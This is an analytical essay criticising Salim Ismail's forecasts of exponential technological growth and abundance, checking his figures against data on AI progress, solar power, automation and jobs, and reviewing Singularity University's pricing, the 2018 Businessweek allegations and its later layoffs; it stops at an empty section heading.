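# Criticisms of Salim Ismail's Technological Optimism and of Singularity University

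## What Ismail argues, and the strongest case for it

Salim Ismail (born 1965) is an Indo-Canadian entrepreneur, author and speaker. He was the founding executive director of Singularity University (SU) and is the lead author of *Exponential Organizations* (2014). SU is a company, not an accredited university, though its founders announced it in 2009 as a nonprofit. It sells executives courses on exponential technologies, meaning those whose performance, or performance per dollar, doubles at roughly regular intervals. OpenExO, the consulting network Ismail later started, names Peter Diamandis as SU's primary founder and first chairman. Before SU, Ismail ran Brickhouse, Yahoo's internal incubator. He now also invests in start-ups and appears regularly on Diamandis's podcast, *Moonshots*. Critics of Ismail and SU call the forecasts hype that nobody can check, and they doubt that cheap technology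 brings abundance. They also object to SU's business and conduct, and to an optimism that they think underrates the danger of catastrophe from AI.

### The argument

Ismail set out his case at length in April 2026 to Geoff Nielson, host of the podcast Digital Disruption, in Info-Tech Research Group's *The AI Comet Has Struck*. He starts from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He says computing has since spread into other fields, and about a dozen technologies now double at their own rates, every 6 to 30 months. In his view, individual technologies have sped up before, but never this many at once. By his account, drones double their performance per dollar every nine months, the resolution of brain imaging doubles every year, and solar energy has doubled every 22 months for about 40 years. He also says AI doubles every eight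 to ten weeks, which is much faster than the range he gives.

A doubling time is meaningless without a stated quantity, and Ismail states none for solar energy or AI. For solar, forty years of doubling every 22 months would be nearly 22 doublings, or growth of about 3.7 million times. Solar panel prices have fallen by more than 99 percent since the mid-1970s, which is a huge drop, but by a factor of hundreds rather than millions. He may mean installed capacity, which has grown much faster than prices have fallen. For AI, doubling every eight to ten weeks would mean a 37- to 90-fold improvement each year, but he does not tell Nielson what is improving.

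Ismail puts more weight on cost than on speed. Through most of history, only governments and large corporate laboratories could afford advanced technology, but now small teams can. His main example is the price of a rocket launch: $600 million for the space shuttle, $60 million for SpaceX, and soon, he expects, $6 million for a younger company, Relativity Space. He adds that a person who spends $20 a month on AI gets basically the same thing as one who spends a million. That is too strong, because although access to AI has become far cheaper, heavy use is still very expensive. His own 2026 book draft, *The Organizational Singularity*, reports that Uber spent its AI budget for the year in four months and that Salesforce's chief executive put his firm's annual bill from the AI company Anthropic at roughly $300 million.

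Ismail next argues that technologies which each double on their own advance even faster in combination, because combining them "adds a whole other multiplier". His examples include electric flying cars, which combine drones and computing, and blockchains, which combine cryptography and computing. His most elaborate example is a data centre in orbit, where a small satellite unfolds solar panels, runs its chips on free power and radiates the heat into space. Elon Musk expects this in two or three years, and Ismail in five to seven.

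Ismail gives no formula for the multiplier. If the value of a combined product is one technology's performance times the other's, the growth rates add, and two technologies with doubling times *a* and *b* give a combination whose value doubles every *ab*/(*a* + *b*). On his figures of nine months for drones and 22 for solar energy, the value of a solar-powered drone would double about every 6.4 months. Often, though, one component holds the others back, and the combination improves only as fast as its slowest-improving part. The general argument does not show which case applies, because that depends on the product.

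Ismail argues that falling costs lead to abundance, his and Diamandis's word for a world in which goods that were scarce become nearly free. He gives two examples where this has already happened. A phone call once cost a dollar a minute, and he now talks to his son by video from anywhere for free. Music used to come on a $20 disc from one of seven or eight companies, and now a subscription covers nearly all of it. He expects health care, education, transport and utilities to become nearly free too, with almost free solar power as the base. His argument is easiest to make for calls and music because both are information, which costs almost nothing to copy.

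### Organizations that scale, institutions that break

Abundance is a problem for businesses that depend on scarcity, and Ismail says that for 10,000 years every business did. His best-known idea addresses this problem. According to unSILOed Podcast's *Exploring Exponential Organizations*, he came to see organizations, not technologies, as the bottleneck after his time at Yahoo, where he watched what he calls a corporate "immune system" reject the disruptive ideas his unit existed to produce. At SU, executives would finish a week of lectures and ask him what they should do on Monday. He and his co-authors studied 150 of the fastest-growing start-ups for a year and a half and wrote down what those firms had in common.

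The result was the exponential organization, or ExO, which he defined for Nielson as one that scales ten times better, faster or cheaper than its peers. OpenExO's *What's an ExO?* gives two definitions. The 2014 definition required an impact at least ten times larger than that of peers, achieved through new organizational techniques that make use of accelerating technologies. The 2023 definition describes a purpose-driven, agile and scalable organization that uses such technologies to digitize its products and make them cheaper, with a tenfold gain in performance over peers that are not ExOs. OpenExO explains that the old wording left unclear what an ExO would be measured against if all its competitors were ExOs too, and that it had come to see a collapse in the marginal cost of supply as the real economic driver. Airbnb, for example, can add a room at almost no cost because a stranger already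 owns it, while Hyatt has to build a hotel.

That is a real insight about a certain kind of company, but it is weaker as evidence that the practices work. Both definitions include the tenfold result, so ExOs outperform their peers by definition. A sample of the fastest-growing firms also leaves out firms that followed the same practices and failed.

Ismail then declares that the economist Ronald Coase's theory of the firm is dead. Coase argued in 1937 that firms exist because coordinating work inside them costs less than contracting for it on the market. Ismail says that outside contracting is now often cheaper. For example, a web page that takes a large company months of approvals costs $50 from a stranger. His argument could also be read as an application of Coase's theory, which predicts that firms will shrink if market transactions become cheap. Ismail also expects smaller firms, and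 in the 2026 draft he writes that the firm will survive mainly as a legal and accountable shell around AI systems.

Ismail worries more about public institutions than about companies, which at least have competitors to push them. He counts about 50 institutions that people use to run the world, including courts, health care, intellectual property and elected government, and he thinks all of them are dissolving. His main example is democracy, which he says decides slowly because it has to bring a whole population along, so voters turn to strongmen who decide quickly and perhaps badly.

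### Two exercises in doubling

Ismail argues that so few people see this coming because they extrapolate in straight lines. Thirty steps of a metre each take him to the other end of his house, and anyone can say where he will be after ten or twenty. But if the distance doubles with every step, he tells Nielson, the thirtieth takes him a billion metres, or 26 times round the world.

The arithmetic is right. Two to the thirtieth power is 1,073,741,824, so the distance is about 1.07 million kilometres, nearly 27 times round the Earth and almost three times as far as the Moon. The example works because the early steps give little sign of the total. The walker has gone one kilometre by the tenth step and about 1,050 kilometres by the twentieth. An observer at step ten who correctly measured the last step at 512 metres, and assumed the next twenty would be the same length, would expect the walk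 to end about 11 kilometres from the start, an estimate too low by a factor of about 95,000.

His other illustration is a sheet of paper 0.1 millimetres thick, which doubles in thickness with each fold.

| Folds | Ismail's description | Actual thickness |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | A metre | 0.82 metres |
| 20 | A football field | 105 metres |
| 38 | Around the world | 27,500 km, about two thirds of the way round |
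| 50 | To the Sun | 113 million km, three quarters of the way |

Where Ismail overestimates, one extra fold more than makes up the difference, so the errors don't affect his point. He says that AI "is doubling at that pattern". If each doubling takes eight to ten weeks, fifty would take about eight to ten years.

Ismail concedes in passing that the fiftieth fold is hard to make, but he should say more about this, since real paper stops folding after a handful of turns. Many technologies follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and then slows as it nears a limit, and an observer cannot tell from the early part of the curve where the limit lies. The illustrations cannot show that doubling will continue, only how far it would go if it did.

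Ismail's co-host Alex Wissner-Gross raised a subtler difficulty in Moonshots' *The 2026 Timeline* (2026), recorded in January. When Ismail said that 2026 would be among the most important years in centuries, Wissner-Gross replied that every point on an exponential feels like the most important one. He is mathematically correct, because moving along an exponential curve is the same as changing the scale of the graph. The curve has no bend at which things "take off", so feeling that we are at one is not evidence that we are.

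### What he concedes

Ismail is less optimistic than his reputation suggests. When Nielson raised former Google executive Mo Gawdat's prediction that a "messy decade" will come before things improve, Ismail agreed and called the next ten years a very big danger point. He said that if people handle the change badly, a new Dark Age could last several hundred years. He used to think that the world would get either a "Star Trek" future of plenty or a "Mad Max" future of war and collapse, and that the task was to tilt it towards the first. He now thinks both are arriving together, with Silicon Valley and Shenzhen as examples of the first and Gaza and Ukraine as examples of the second. The 2026 draft describes a narrower "Turbulent Transition" for companies, lasting until about 2031, in which most firms pay for the old way of working and the new one at the same time.

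He supports a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. He thinks governments will have to adopt something like it but has "very little confidence" that they know how to get there. He also criticises technology's effect on children, saying that digital devices do them incredible damage and that they should not have any until they are at least 16. Twice in the conversation he warns Nielson that he wears rose-coloured glasses, and he says he could be wrong about jobs for that reason.

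Ismail doubts the idea of artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at any intellectual task, which may surprise anyone who knows him through SU's name. "I call B.S. on the whole thing," he told Nielson. At last count, he had found 14 definitions of the term. Investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into a concept that, he says, nobody can define or test. He argues that there are several kinds of intelligence, and on Moonshots he listed five: finding patterns in data, the collective intelligence of groups, evolution, moving through a physical world, and conscious awareness. Present AI mostly does the first. He called AGI "complementary" to human intelligence and not a copy of it. He used an example from the investor Reid Hoffman, that no person is at once the world's best artist, marine biologist and accountant, but a machine might be, and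 it could find connections that no specialist would.

Ismail's doubts go back to at least 2011. Danaylov (2011), in *We Are Already Gods, We Might As Well Start Acting As Such*, recorded with some surprise that the founding director of Singularity University was not a singularitarian, someone who believes that machine intelligence will overtake human intelligence. Yet Ismail also says that the singularity has begun, using the word more loosely to mean a time when change outruns every model people have for predicting it. Others now use it similarly. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, reports that Silicon Valley's leaders see a turning point at which AI drives change faster than humans can keep up. Although Ismail is sceptical about AGI, he predicted in the same conversation with Nielson that AI would solve all of mathematics, and with it physics and materials science, within months.

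### What speaks for him

The strongest case for Ismail assumes that a few inputs that nearly everything else uses, such as energy, computing and machine intelligence, will keep getting cheaper or better at a compounding rate, and that most people will keep underestimating the result. Ismail claims more than this, but the case does not require a dozen technologies or a doubling every eight weeks.

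The record is long in both energy and computing. The price of solar panels has fallen for half a century, through several periods in which the decline might have stopped. Intel's first microprocessor, in 1971, had about 2,300 transistors, and Nvidia's Blackwell processor of 2024 has 208 billion. The count doubled a little over 26 times in 53 years, or almost exactly once every two years. The cost of each transistor also fell for most of that time. A forecaster who assumed in 1990 that both trends would continue would have done very well.

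His most striking evidence comes from AI. The Moonshots hosts played a clip in which Daniela Amodei, the president of Anthropic, said that the company's Claude model could write code about as well as many of its own developers. She has an interest in saying so, and she added that Claude still could not do many things that people can. A cleaner measure is FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard math problems run by the research organization Epoch AI. When its most difficult level, Tier 4, opened in July 2025, the best system scored about 5 percent. In September 2026 the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version and had solved the last problem in it that no AI had solved before. Epoch declared the tier saturated.

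Taken at face value, the score doubled about every 14 weeks. A score with a ceiling of 100 cannot keep doubling, so the rise does not support Ismail's figure of eight to ten weeks, and one saturated benchmark covers far less than all of mathematics. But the sceptics who saw 5 percent and expected years of slow progress made the mistake he describes, because the test lasted only 14 months before it was saturated.

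## Whether the forecasts can be tested and whether abundance follows

A forecast can fail only if the forecaster has said what will happen and by when. Ismail often leaves out one or the other, so critics call his forecasts unfalsifiable, meaning that no outcome would count against them. He describes a doubling every eight to ten weeks without saying what doubles. He now says his "Star Trek" and "Mad Max" futures will arrive together, so both a new drone-delivery service and a new war would count as support. He expects the better future to follow a dangerous decade but gives no date by which it should have arrived.

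He also has other arguments that shield his forecasts from challenge. In the Info-Tech Research Group interview, he placed civilization on the "hype cycle", a chart from the consultancy Gartner that shows hopes for a technology peaking, collapsing and then slowly recovering. Either a boom or a bust would fit that chart. He also attributes much of the disbelief he meets to the amygdala, a part of the brain involved in detecting threats. That may be true of some sceptics, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

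Some of his forecasts do have dates. He hopes for abundant energy, and with it far less war, within two to four years of April 2026. His forecast that AI would solve mathematics within months also covered energy generation and climate change. Eight months later AI has solved several famous open problems, so the part about mathematics was not silly. But solving all of mathematics was impossible from the start, because Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no mechanical procedure can decide every mathematical statement. If he meant something less, he set no threshold that anyone could check. The charge therefore fits his overall story better than his individual predictions, and he could fix much of the problem by naming a quantity and a date each time.

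In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and scholar Grba (2025) finds the same fault in AI speculation generally. Grba argues that concepts such as AGI and the singularity are vague enough to leave room for unfounded claims, and that the industry has built a culture of overpromising on them. Ismail would agree about AGI. But Grba's argument is better at explaining why hype spreads than at showing that a given forecast is false. People with a motive to exaggerate are sometimes right, so a forecast has to be checked against measurements.

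### Does AI double every eight to ten weeks?

The best-known measure to compare with Ismail's figure of 37- to 90-fold growth a year comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR's researchers time human experts on software tasks, then estimate the task length at which an AI agent succeeds half the time. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January and then estimated a doubling time of 131 days for the period since 2023. That is very fast, about sevenfold growth a year, but Ismail's figures imply a doubling time only about half as long.

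The METR trend is fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time never changed by 10 percent or more. The task lengths are less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could plausibly shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

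Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Estimates based on real work are lower still. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared projections from benchmark scores with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The projection for September 2026 was that the best models would complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80 percent reliability. The comparison implies about 12 minutes on OpenAI's data and 9 on Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied. Benchmark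 tasks are tidy and have clear success criteria, unlike much office work.

Efficiency is another candidate. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated how much less computing power developers need each year to train a model of a given capability. Their central estimate is a sixfold reduction a year, or a doubling of efficiency about every 4.6 months. Their range runs from 1-fold (no progress) to 50-fold (a doubling every nine weeks). Ismail's number is near the very top of that range.

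His figure holds up best for price. Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that could match a fixed test score. For GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions, that price fell 40-fold a year, halving every 9.8 weeks. In March 2023, GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens (the chunks of text that AI companies bill for) and scored 33 percent. By December 2024, a small model called Phi 4 scored 53 percent at 12 cents per million tokens. GPT-4's score was a low threshold, since guessing on a four-option test gives 25 percent, and for other milestones prices fell between 9- and 900-fold a year. Epoch AI's data end in early 2025, and it doubted that the fastest declines would last.

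Prices fall more slowly in other series. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual falls in the cost of a correct answer, 24.5-fold on one set of maths problems and 3.23-fold on another. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that token prices took 1.10 years to halve for economy models and 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.

| Quantity | Source | Improvement per year | Time to double (or halve) |
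|---|---|---|---|
| Price of GPT-4's score on science questions | Epoch AI | 40-fold | 10 weeks |
| Cost of a correct answer, MATH 500 | *The Price of Progress* | 24.5-fold | 11 weeks |
| Task length at 50 percent success, since 2023 | METR | 7-fold | 19 weeks |
| Training compute for a given capability | Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 20 weeks |
| Cost of a correct answer, AIME 2024 | *The Price of Progress* | 3.2-fold | 31 weeks |
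| Token price, economy models | Du | 1.9-fold | 57 weeks |

So Ismail's figure is defensible as a claim about how fast existing AI gets cheaper, but it is off by a factor of about two for how fast the best AI improves, at least on METR's measure. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) compares a 16-month doubling in efficiency with a 280-fold fall in cost over two years, and acknowledges that no single rate applies to all of AI. Ismail still uses a single rate, which he illustrates with a sheet of paper folded fifty times. Fifty halvings would cut GPT-4's price from $37.50 to about $3 × 10⁻¹⁴ per million tokens, too little to cover the electricity the chips would still need.

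### Where doubling stops

Even a correct doubling time doesn't show whether the growth is good or how long it will last. Danaylov (2018), in *On Singularity University and the Danger of Being Exponential*, attacked SU's slogan "Be Exponential" on the grounds that exponential growth can be bad, as it was with the Black Death and the Spanish flu. He argued that growth is a means and that technology amplifies whatever people put into it, so a slogan about speed leaves out the only part that matters, the purpose of the growth. He is right about the slogan, but the objection is weaker against Ismail, who names ends such as clean water and better medicine and tells companies to start from a purpose.

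Danaylov's example of epidemics also shows how exponential growth ends. The number of infections keeps doubling only while most of the people exposed can still catch the disease. As fewer people remain susceptible, growth slows and the curve bends into an S. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles each step, but cannot exceed 1,000. The usual formula for an S-curve gives its size after *t* steps as 1,000/(1 + 999/2^*t*).

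| Step | Pure doubling | S-curve, ceiling 1,000 | S-curve, ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 929 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 7,662 |

At step 5 the three columns are nearly the same, and ordinary measurement error would hide the difference. By step 15 the pure exponential is 34 times as high as the lower S-curve. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting an S-curve to its data. It had seen no slowdown, and without one, tiny changes in the data produce very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason to describe the past with an exponential, but it isn't evidence that the ceiling is far away.

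Ismail's best reply is that one S-curve can take over from another. Computing moved from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits, and kept improving after each technology reached its limits. Three S-curves that each rose a thousandfold would together produce the billionfold growth of his thirty steps, though probably in more than thirty steps.

Ho and colleagues provide evidence of this kind for AI. Scores on individual benchmarks tend to follow an S-curve and saturate within months or years. When the researchers put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale, capability showed a long, roughly linear rise, which corresponds to exponential growth in task length. The rate of improvement nearly doubled around April 2024, shortly before models trained to reason step by step became common. But the method also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none, so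 this evidence is only suggestive.

However, someone has to discover each new curve, and it may not arrive before the old one flattens. If Ismail answers every slowdown by saying that the next curve is on its way, the forecast becomes unfalsifiable again. To make it testable, he would need to say how long a pause he would accept before abandoning it.

### Bank tellers, robots and seawater

Ismail argues that cheap technology brings abundance using examples that anyone can check, such as the cash machine. He says that people feared it would put millions of bank tellers out of work, but that the cost of running a branch fell tenfold, banks opened ten times as many branches, and the number of tellers "didn't change at all".

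The economist James Bessen (2015) gives the American figures behind this story in *Toil and Technology*. The average urban branch needed 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, while the number of urban branches rose by 43 percent. Together, these changes imply about 7 percent fewer tellers, so Ismail is roughly right that the job survived. But a 43 percent increase is far less than a tenfold one. Even from 1970 to 2010, the number of American bank branches only about quadrupled, and part of that growth came from states relaxing limits on branching.

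The story also leaves out the later decline in teller jobs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 560,000 tellers in 2010 and about 350,000 in 2023, a fall of more than a third. Cash machines had taken over one of a teller's tasks and made branches cheaper to run, but online and mobile banking then let customers avoid the branch. Ismail's example supports the claim that automating part of a job can preserve it for decades, but it also shows that jobs can disappear when a later technology removes the need for them. He expects AI to take over most knowledge work, which seems closer to the effect of mobile banking than to that of cash machines.

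As his second example, he says that South Korea, Sweden and Germany have the most robots and the lowest unemployment in the world. All three rank in the top ten for robots per factory worker, with South Korea first, although Singapore and China were ahead of Germany and Sweden in the International Federation of Robotics' count for 2023. On the measure used for international comparison, unemployment in 2025 was a little under 3 percent in South Korea and a little under 4 percent in Germany. Sweden doesn't fit his claim, because its rate was close to 9 percent, among the highest in the European Union.

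Three hand-picked countries would prove little in any case, because low unemployment could be a cause of automation rather than a result of it. Firms that cannot find workers have more reason to buy robots. Comparisons of regions within a country are more informative, but their results differ. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Robots and Jobs*, found that one more robot per thousand American workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points. Dauth and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, found that robots eliminated manufacturing jobs in Germany but that new service jobs made up for the loss. The German study would support Ismail's case better than the national unemployment rates do.

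The third example is water. Ismail says that once energy is free, desalination becomes free, and that clean water removes half the world's infectious disease. A modern plant forces seawater through membranes and uses about 3.5 kilowatt-hours of electricity per cubic metre, which costs about 25 cents at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour. If the water costs 80 cents a cubic metre in total, a reasonable round figure, energy makes up 31 percent of that. Free electricity would lower the total to about 55 cents, which would still be needed to cover the plant, membranes, chemicals, staff and brine disposal. Where electricity costs 15 cents a kilowatt-hour, energy's share rises to nearly half.

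Even at 80 cents a cubic metre, desalinated water is cheap enough to drink. A person who uses 50 litres a day needs about 18 cubic metres a year, which would cost less than $15. For people near the sea who lack clean water, the absence of pipes, sewers and working utilities is probably a bigger obstacle than the price of electricity. But desalinated water would be too expensive for growing wheat even if energy were free, because it would still cost 55 cents a cubic metre. A kilogram of wheat takes roughly a cubic metre of water to grow and sells for about 20 to 25 cents.

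### Cheap code and scarce jobs

The desalination calculation illustrates a general limit. If an input makes up 31 percent of a product's cost, making that input free cuts the cost by only 31 percent, unless people also find a different way to make the product. Software now provides a test of this limit, because AI has made writing code much cheaper.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match. A simple model shows how both figures could be true. Suppose writing code takes 36 percent of the work behind a release, and the rest goes to deciding what to build, testing and reviewing. If programmers then write code 2.8 times as fast, they finish releases 1.3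 times as fast. If code took no time at all, releases would rise by only 56 percent. Ismail could answer that AI will speed up testing and reviewing too. It may, but then the forecast depends on those steps and not on the price of code.

Ismail expects a typical company to need only 20 to 30 percent of its present workforce, but he also expects there to be five times as many companies, which would make up for the lost jobs. This would work if the new companies were as large as the shrunken old ones, but he expects companies of five to ten people to become common. If a firm went from 1,000 employees to 250, it would take 75 to 150 companies of that size to employ the other 750.

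Ismail's main argument is that every earlier wave of automation ended with more work, and he does not accept that this time is different. Yet his case for abundance depends on this time being different, with a dozen technologies doubling together as never before. He could hold both views, but he would have to explain why jobs should follow the old pattern if everything else departs from it.

The evidence so far is mixed. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (Head Topics, 2026) reported that Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Hiring of young Canadians had also fallen in jobs with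 little exposure to AI, which suggests that the decline there had another cause. Neither result looks like the mass unemployment that Ismail's critics fear. But the American result suggests that the adjustment to AI may hurt people starting their careers, and an eventual rise in total employment would not necessarily help them.

### Solar power and the telephone

Ismail's case is strongest where a cheap input has already changed how people live. Worldwide solar capacity grew from a little over 1 gigawatt in 2000 to about 2,000 gigawatts by the end of 2024. It doubled nearly 11 times in 24 years, or about once every 27 months, so his figure of 22 months is fairly close if he means installed capacity. Forecasters who extrapolated linearly from the early data missed most of this growth.

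Communications are a better example than they may seem, because they also needed physical infrastructure. Copying a video call costs almost nothing, but carrying it took masts, cables, satellites and billions of handsets. Companies built them, and the number of people online rose from about 400 million in 2000 to around 6 billion in 2025. Many of these people live in places that never had a full landline network. Cheaper electronics made it worth building a different kind of network, so a critic would have been wrong to argue in 1995 that cheap chips would not bring phones to poor villages because chips are only a small part of a phone network.

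The share-of-cost argument therefore applies mainly to the effect of cheap inputs on existing products, and much less to new products. Solar power is now a case of the first kind. Panels are so cheap that they make up only a small part of what an American household pays for a rooftop system, and most of the bill goes on labour, permits, other equipment and the installer's overheads. Further falls in panel prices will therefore do little for that household. Cheaper batteries, simpler installation and faster permits would help more, and faster permits depend on the public institutions that Ismail says are dissolving.

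## Singularity University's business and the reports of 2018

Other critics focus on SU's business rather than the forecasts it sold. SU taught executives that technology makes scarce goods nearly free, and that companies must reorganize around this or fail. Its own prices and management show how far it followed that advice.

### From summer school to executive seminars

The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who founded SU with Diamandis, announced it in a TED talk in February 2009. SU leased its campus from NASA, and Google was a donor, though Halbur (2009), in *Google and NASA Team Up to Save the World*, described it as a joint project of the two. Digital Trends' *From Google And NASA, Singularity U* put Google's gift at $1 million and tuition at $25,000 for a nine-week summer course, later extended to ten. In HuffPost's *Founding of the Singularity University* (2009), Diamandis also thanked the investment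 firm ePlanet Ventures and a dozen individual backers. About 40 students attended the first summer. Kurzweil, quoted in Scientific American's *Singularity University*, wanted them to apply fast-improving technologies to problems such as poverty and disease.

Executive courses soon earned about as much as the summer program for much less teaching. KQED's *cutting edge technology taught at singular university* describes an early week-long course for which about 80 people, including Defense Department officials, paid $12,000 each. At full price, the course would have brought in about $960,000, compared with $1 million from 40 summer students. A reporter for The Daily Beast attended a later course for which 98 executives from 44 countries had paid $14,000 each, or about $1.37 million in all.

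In 2012, Higher Ed Dive reported that the leaders of SU, then still a nonprofit, were considering changing it to a benefit corporation, a type of for-profit company that California offers for businesses with a social purpose. The new company, Singularity Education Group, took over the SU name in 2013. Singularity University has since said that its income comes from contributions by individuals, investors and corporate partners, and from sales of memberships, courses and events.

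The summer programme was expensive at first, but Google later gave $1.5 million a year, and for a time students paid nothing. By 2019, according to Bloomberg, SU had renamed it the Global Startup Program and was charging $30,000 for two three-week sessions and a year of online networking.

| Course | Price | Time in person | Price per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer programme, 2009 | $25,000 | 9 weeks | $2,800 |
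| Early executive course | $12,000 | 1 week | $12,000 |
| Global Startup Program, 2019 | $30,000 | 6 weeks | $5,000 |
| Executive programme, 2019 | $14,500 | 1 week | $14,500 |

There is nothing wrong with charging executives a lot, especially if the money pays for free places for others. But SU's flagship programme had depended on Google for its free places and lost that support in 2017.

### The *Businessweek* investigation

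*Future U Has A Dark Past* (McBride, 2018), published in *Bloomberg Businessweek* in February 2018, is the most serious account of SU's conduct. McBride drew on police files, other documents and interviews with students and staff. She reported that a teacher had allegedly sexually assaulted a former student, that an executive had stolen more than $15,000, and that a former employee alleged discrimination over gender and disability. She also reported that after Google withdrew its funding, SU suspended the summer programme and dismissed 14 of its roughly 170 staff. Vivek Wadhwa, who ran the faculty until 2013, told her that SU had "lost its soul".

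Bloomberg returned to the story in November 2019 and dated the assault, which it still described as alleged, to 2013. It gave no outcome for any of the accusations. Ismail helped to build SU, but none of the allegations concern his own conduct, and he is not mentioned in McBride's summary of them, the 2019 report or SU's published reply.

SU's chief executive, Rob Nail, replied within two days in *Rob Nail Commentary on Bloomberg Businessweek Article* (Nail, 2018). He said that many of the accusations concerned a predecessor organization and people who had never been part of the present company. This defence is weak, at least for the years just before the company replaced the nonprofit. By Bloomberg's account, Nail had led SU for eight years by late 2019, so he ran both.

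Nail and McBride agree that the programme lost Google funding and that 14 people lost their jobs, but they disagree about the order of events. In McBride's account, Google pulled out and then SU cut jobs. Nail said that SU had decided months earlier to postpone and redesign the programme, and that Google reduced its support in response. He added that Google had reaffirmed its funding for another SU start-up initiative, and that the 14 employees lost their jobs because they had no work during the redesign. His version is plausible, and he was in a position to know, but he published no dated documents to support it.

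Nail also wrote that SU did not tolerate discrimination or impropriety, and that outside audits had repeatedly found its employment practices "consistent and compliant". He did not name the auditors. Such audits could help answer the discrimination claim, but they would reveal little about an assault or a theft, and his reply does not mention the theft.

### Layoffs and the present business

When McBride's article came out, SU had just raised $32 million from investors. SU announced that Erik Anderson, founder of the investment firm WestRiver Group, would become chairman and that a Boeing executive would join the board. Nail wrote that he was more than encouraged about the path ahead.

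Twenty-one months later Anderson told the faculty by email that Nail was leaving and that SU would cut staff. A person familiar with the plan told Bloomberg that SU would cut about 60 jobs, and that many of those affected heard the news at an SU summit in Athens. California EDD's *WARN Report* (2020), the state's list of large layoffs, includes 62 permanent job losses at SU's Santa Clara office from 11 January 2020, which are almost certainly the same cuts. LayoffTracker's *Singularity Education Group layoffs in 2020*, compiled from state notices, gives the same number. A separate LayoffTracker page lists 41 more workers, whom SU notified on 3 April 2020 and laid off on 15 April.

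The pandemic cannot explain the first round, but it probably explains the second, since California's stay-at-home order had made in-person courses impossible two weeks earlier. In the two rounds, 103 people lost their jobs at a company that had employed about 170 before the cuts McBride reported.

A worse embarrassment followed in January 2021, when Diamandis hosted a summit in Santa Monica for Abundance 360, a seminar business that had become part of SU. *MIT Technology Review* reported that the event was mostly maskless and broke a local stay-at-home order, and that the coronavirus spread widely among the people there. Diamandis, whose organization had often warned people not to underestimate exponential growth, wrote afterwards that he had thought he could create an "immunity bubble" and had been wrong.

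SU still sells a five-day executive programme, consulting and memberships. SU and its local partners also hold summits abroad, recently in Spain, South Africa, Brazil and India. Abundance 360 is still part of the business, and Ismail spoke at its Abundance Summit in 2026.

### "Create scarcity to sell abundance"

Danaylov, who objected to the slogan "Be Exponential" in 2018, had attacked SU more broadly three years earlier. In *The Emperor Has No Clothes*, using his pen name, Socrates (2015), he told a meetup organized by SU in the Netherlands that SU was not about the singularity, not a university and not an exponential organization. He summed up its business model as "Create scarcity to sell abundance".

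The complaint about the name is accurate, and by Danaylov's own account, Ismail often told audiences the same thing. But the complaint doesn't matter much, because a school can teach well under a misleading name. SU also had some connection with the singularity, since it acquired the Singularity Summit, an annual AI conference, in 2012, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

The charge about scarcity is more serious. Danaylov said that SU had hundreds of recorded lectures it would not release, and that some of its faculty feared nobody would pay to attend if it did. On Ismail's account, information such as recorded lectures should be among the first things to become nearly free, and MIT, Stanford and Harvard had already put many of their courses online for free. Danaylov also said that SU's fee for a company event had risen from about $100,000 to between $250,000 and $500,000.

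SU gave away some material, including the articles on its news site, Singularity Hub. It could also have argued that executives pay mainly to meet each other and question the speakers in person, which a video doesn't allow. That is a fair defence of the price, but it also shows a limit to abundance. Part of the value of a room of 98 executives comes from excluding most people, and cheaper technology cannot make exclusive access plentiful.

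Danaylov's evidence was strongest for the third charge. He had never met a faculty member or summer student who thought SU was an exponential organization, and he reported that Ismail had said in an interview that it was not. He also applied SU's exponential arithmetic to its stated goal of helping a billion people within ten years. If the number doubled every year and reached a billion in year ten, it should have reached 125 million in year seven. He could not find one of humanity's great problems on which SU had directly made a measurable difference.

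His own record as a forecaster is mixed. He guessed that SU's owners were preparing to sell it, most likely to Google, but Google cut its support for SU two years later. He told his audience that he had once hoped to write for Singularity Hub and had never heard back. After he published the talk, Nail phoned him and said some of his points were good and others bad, but did not say which.

### Does the ExO method work?

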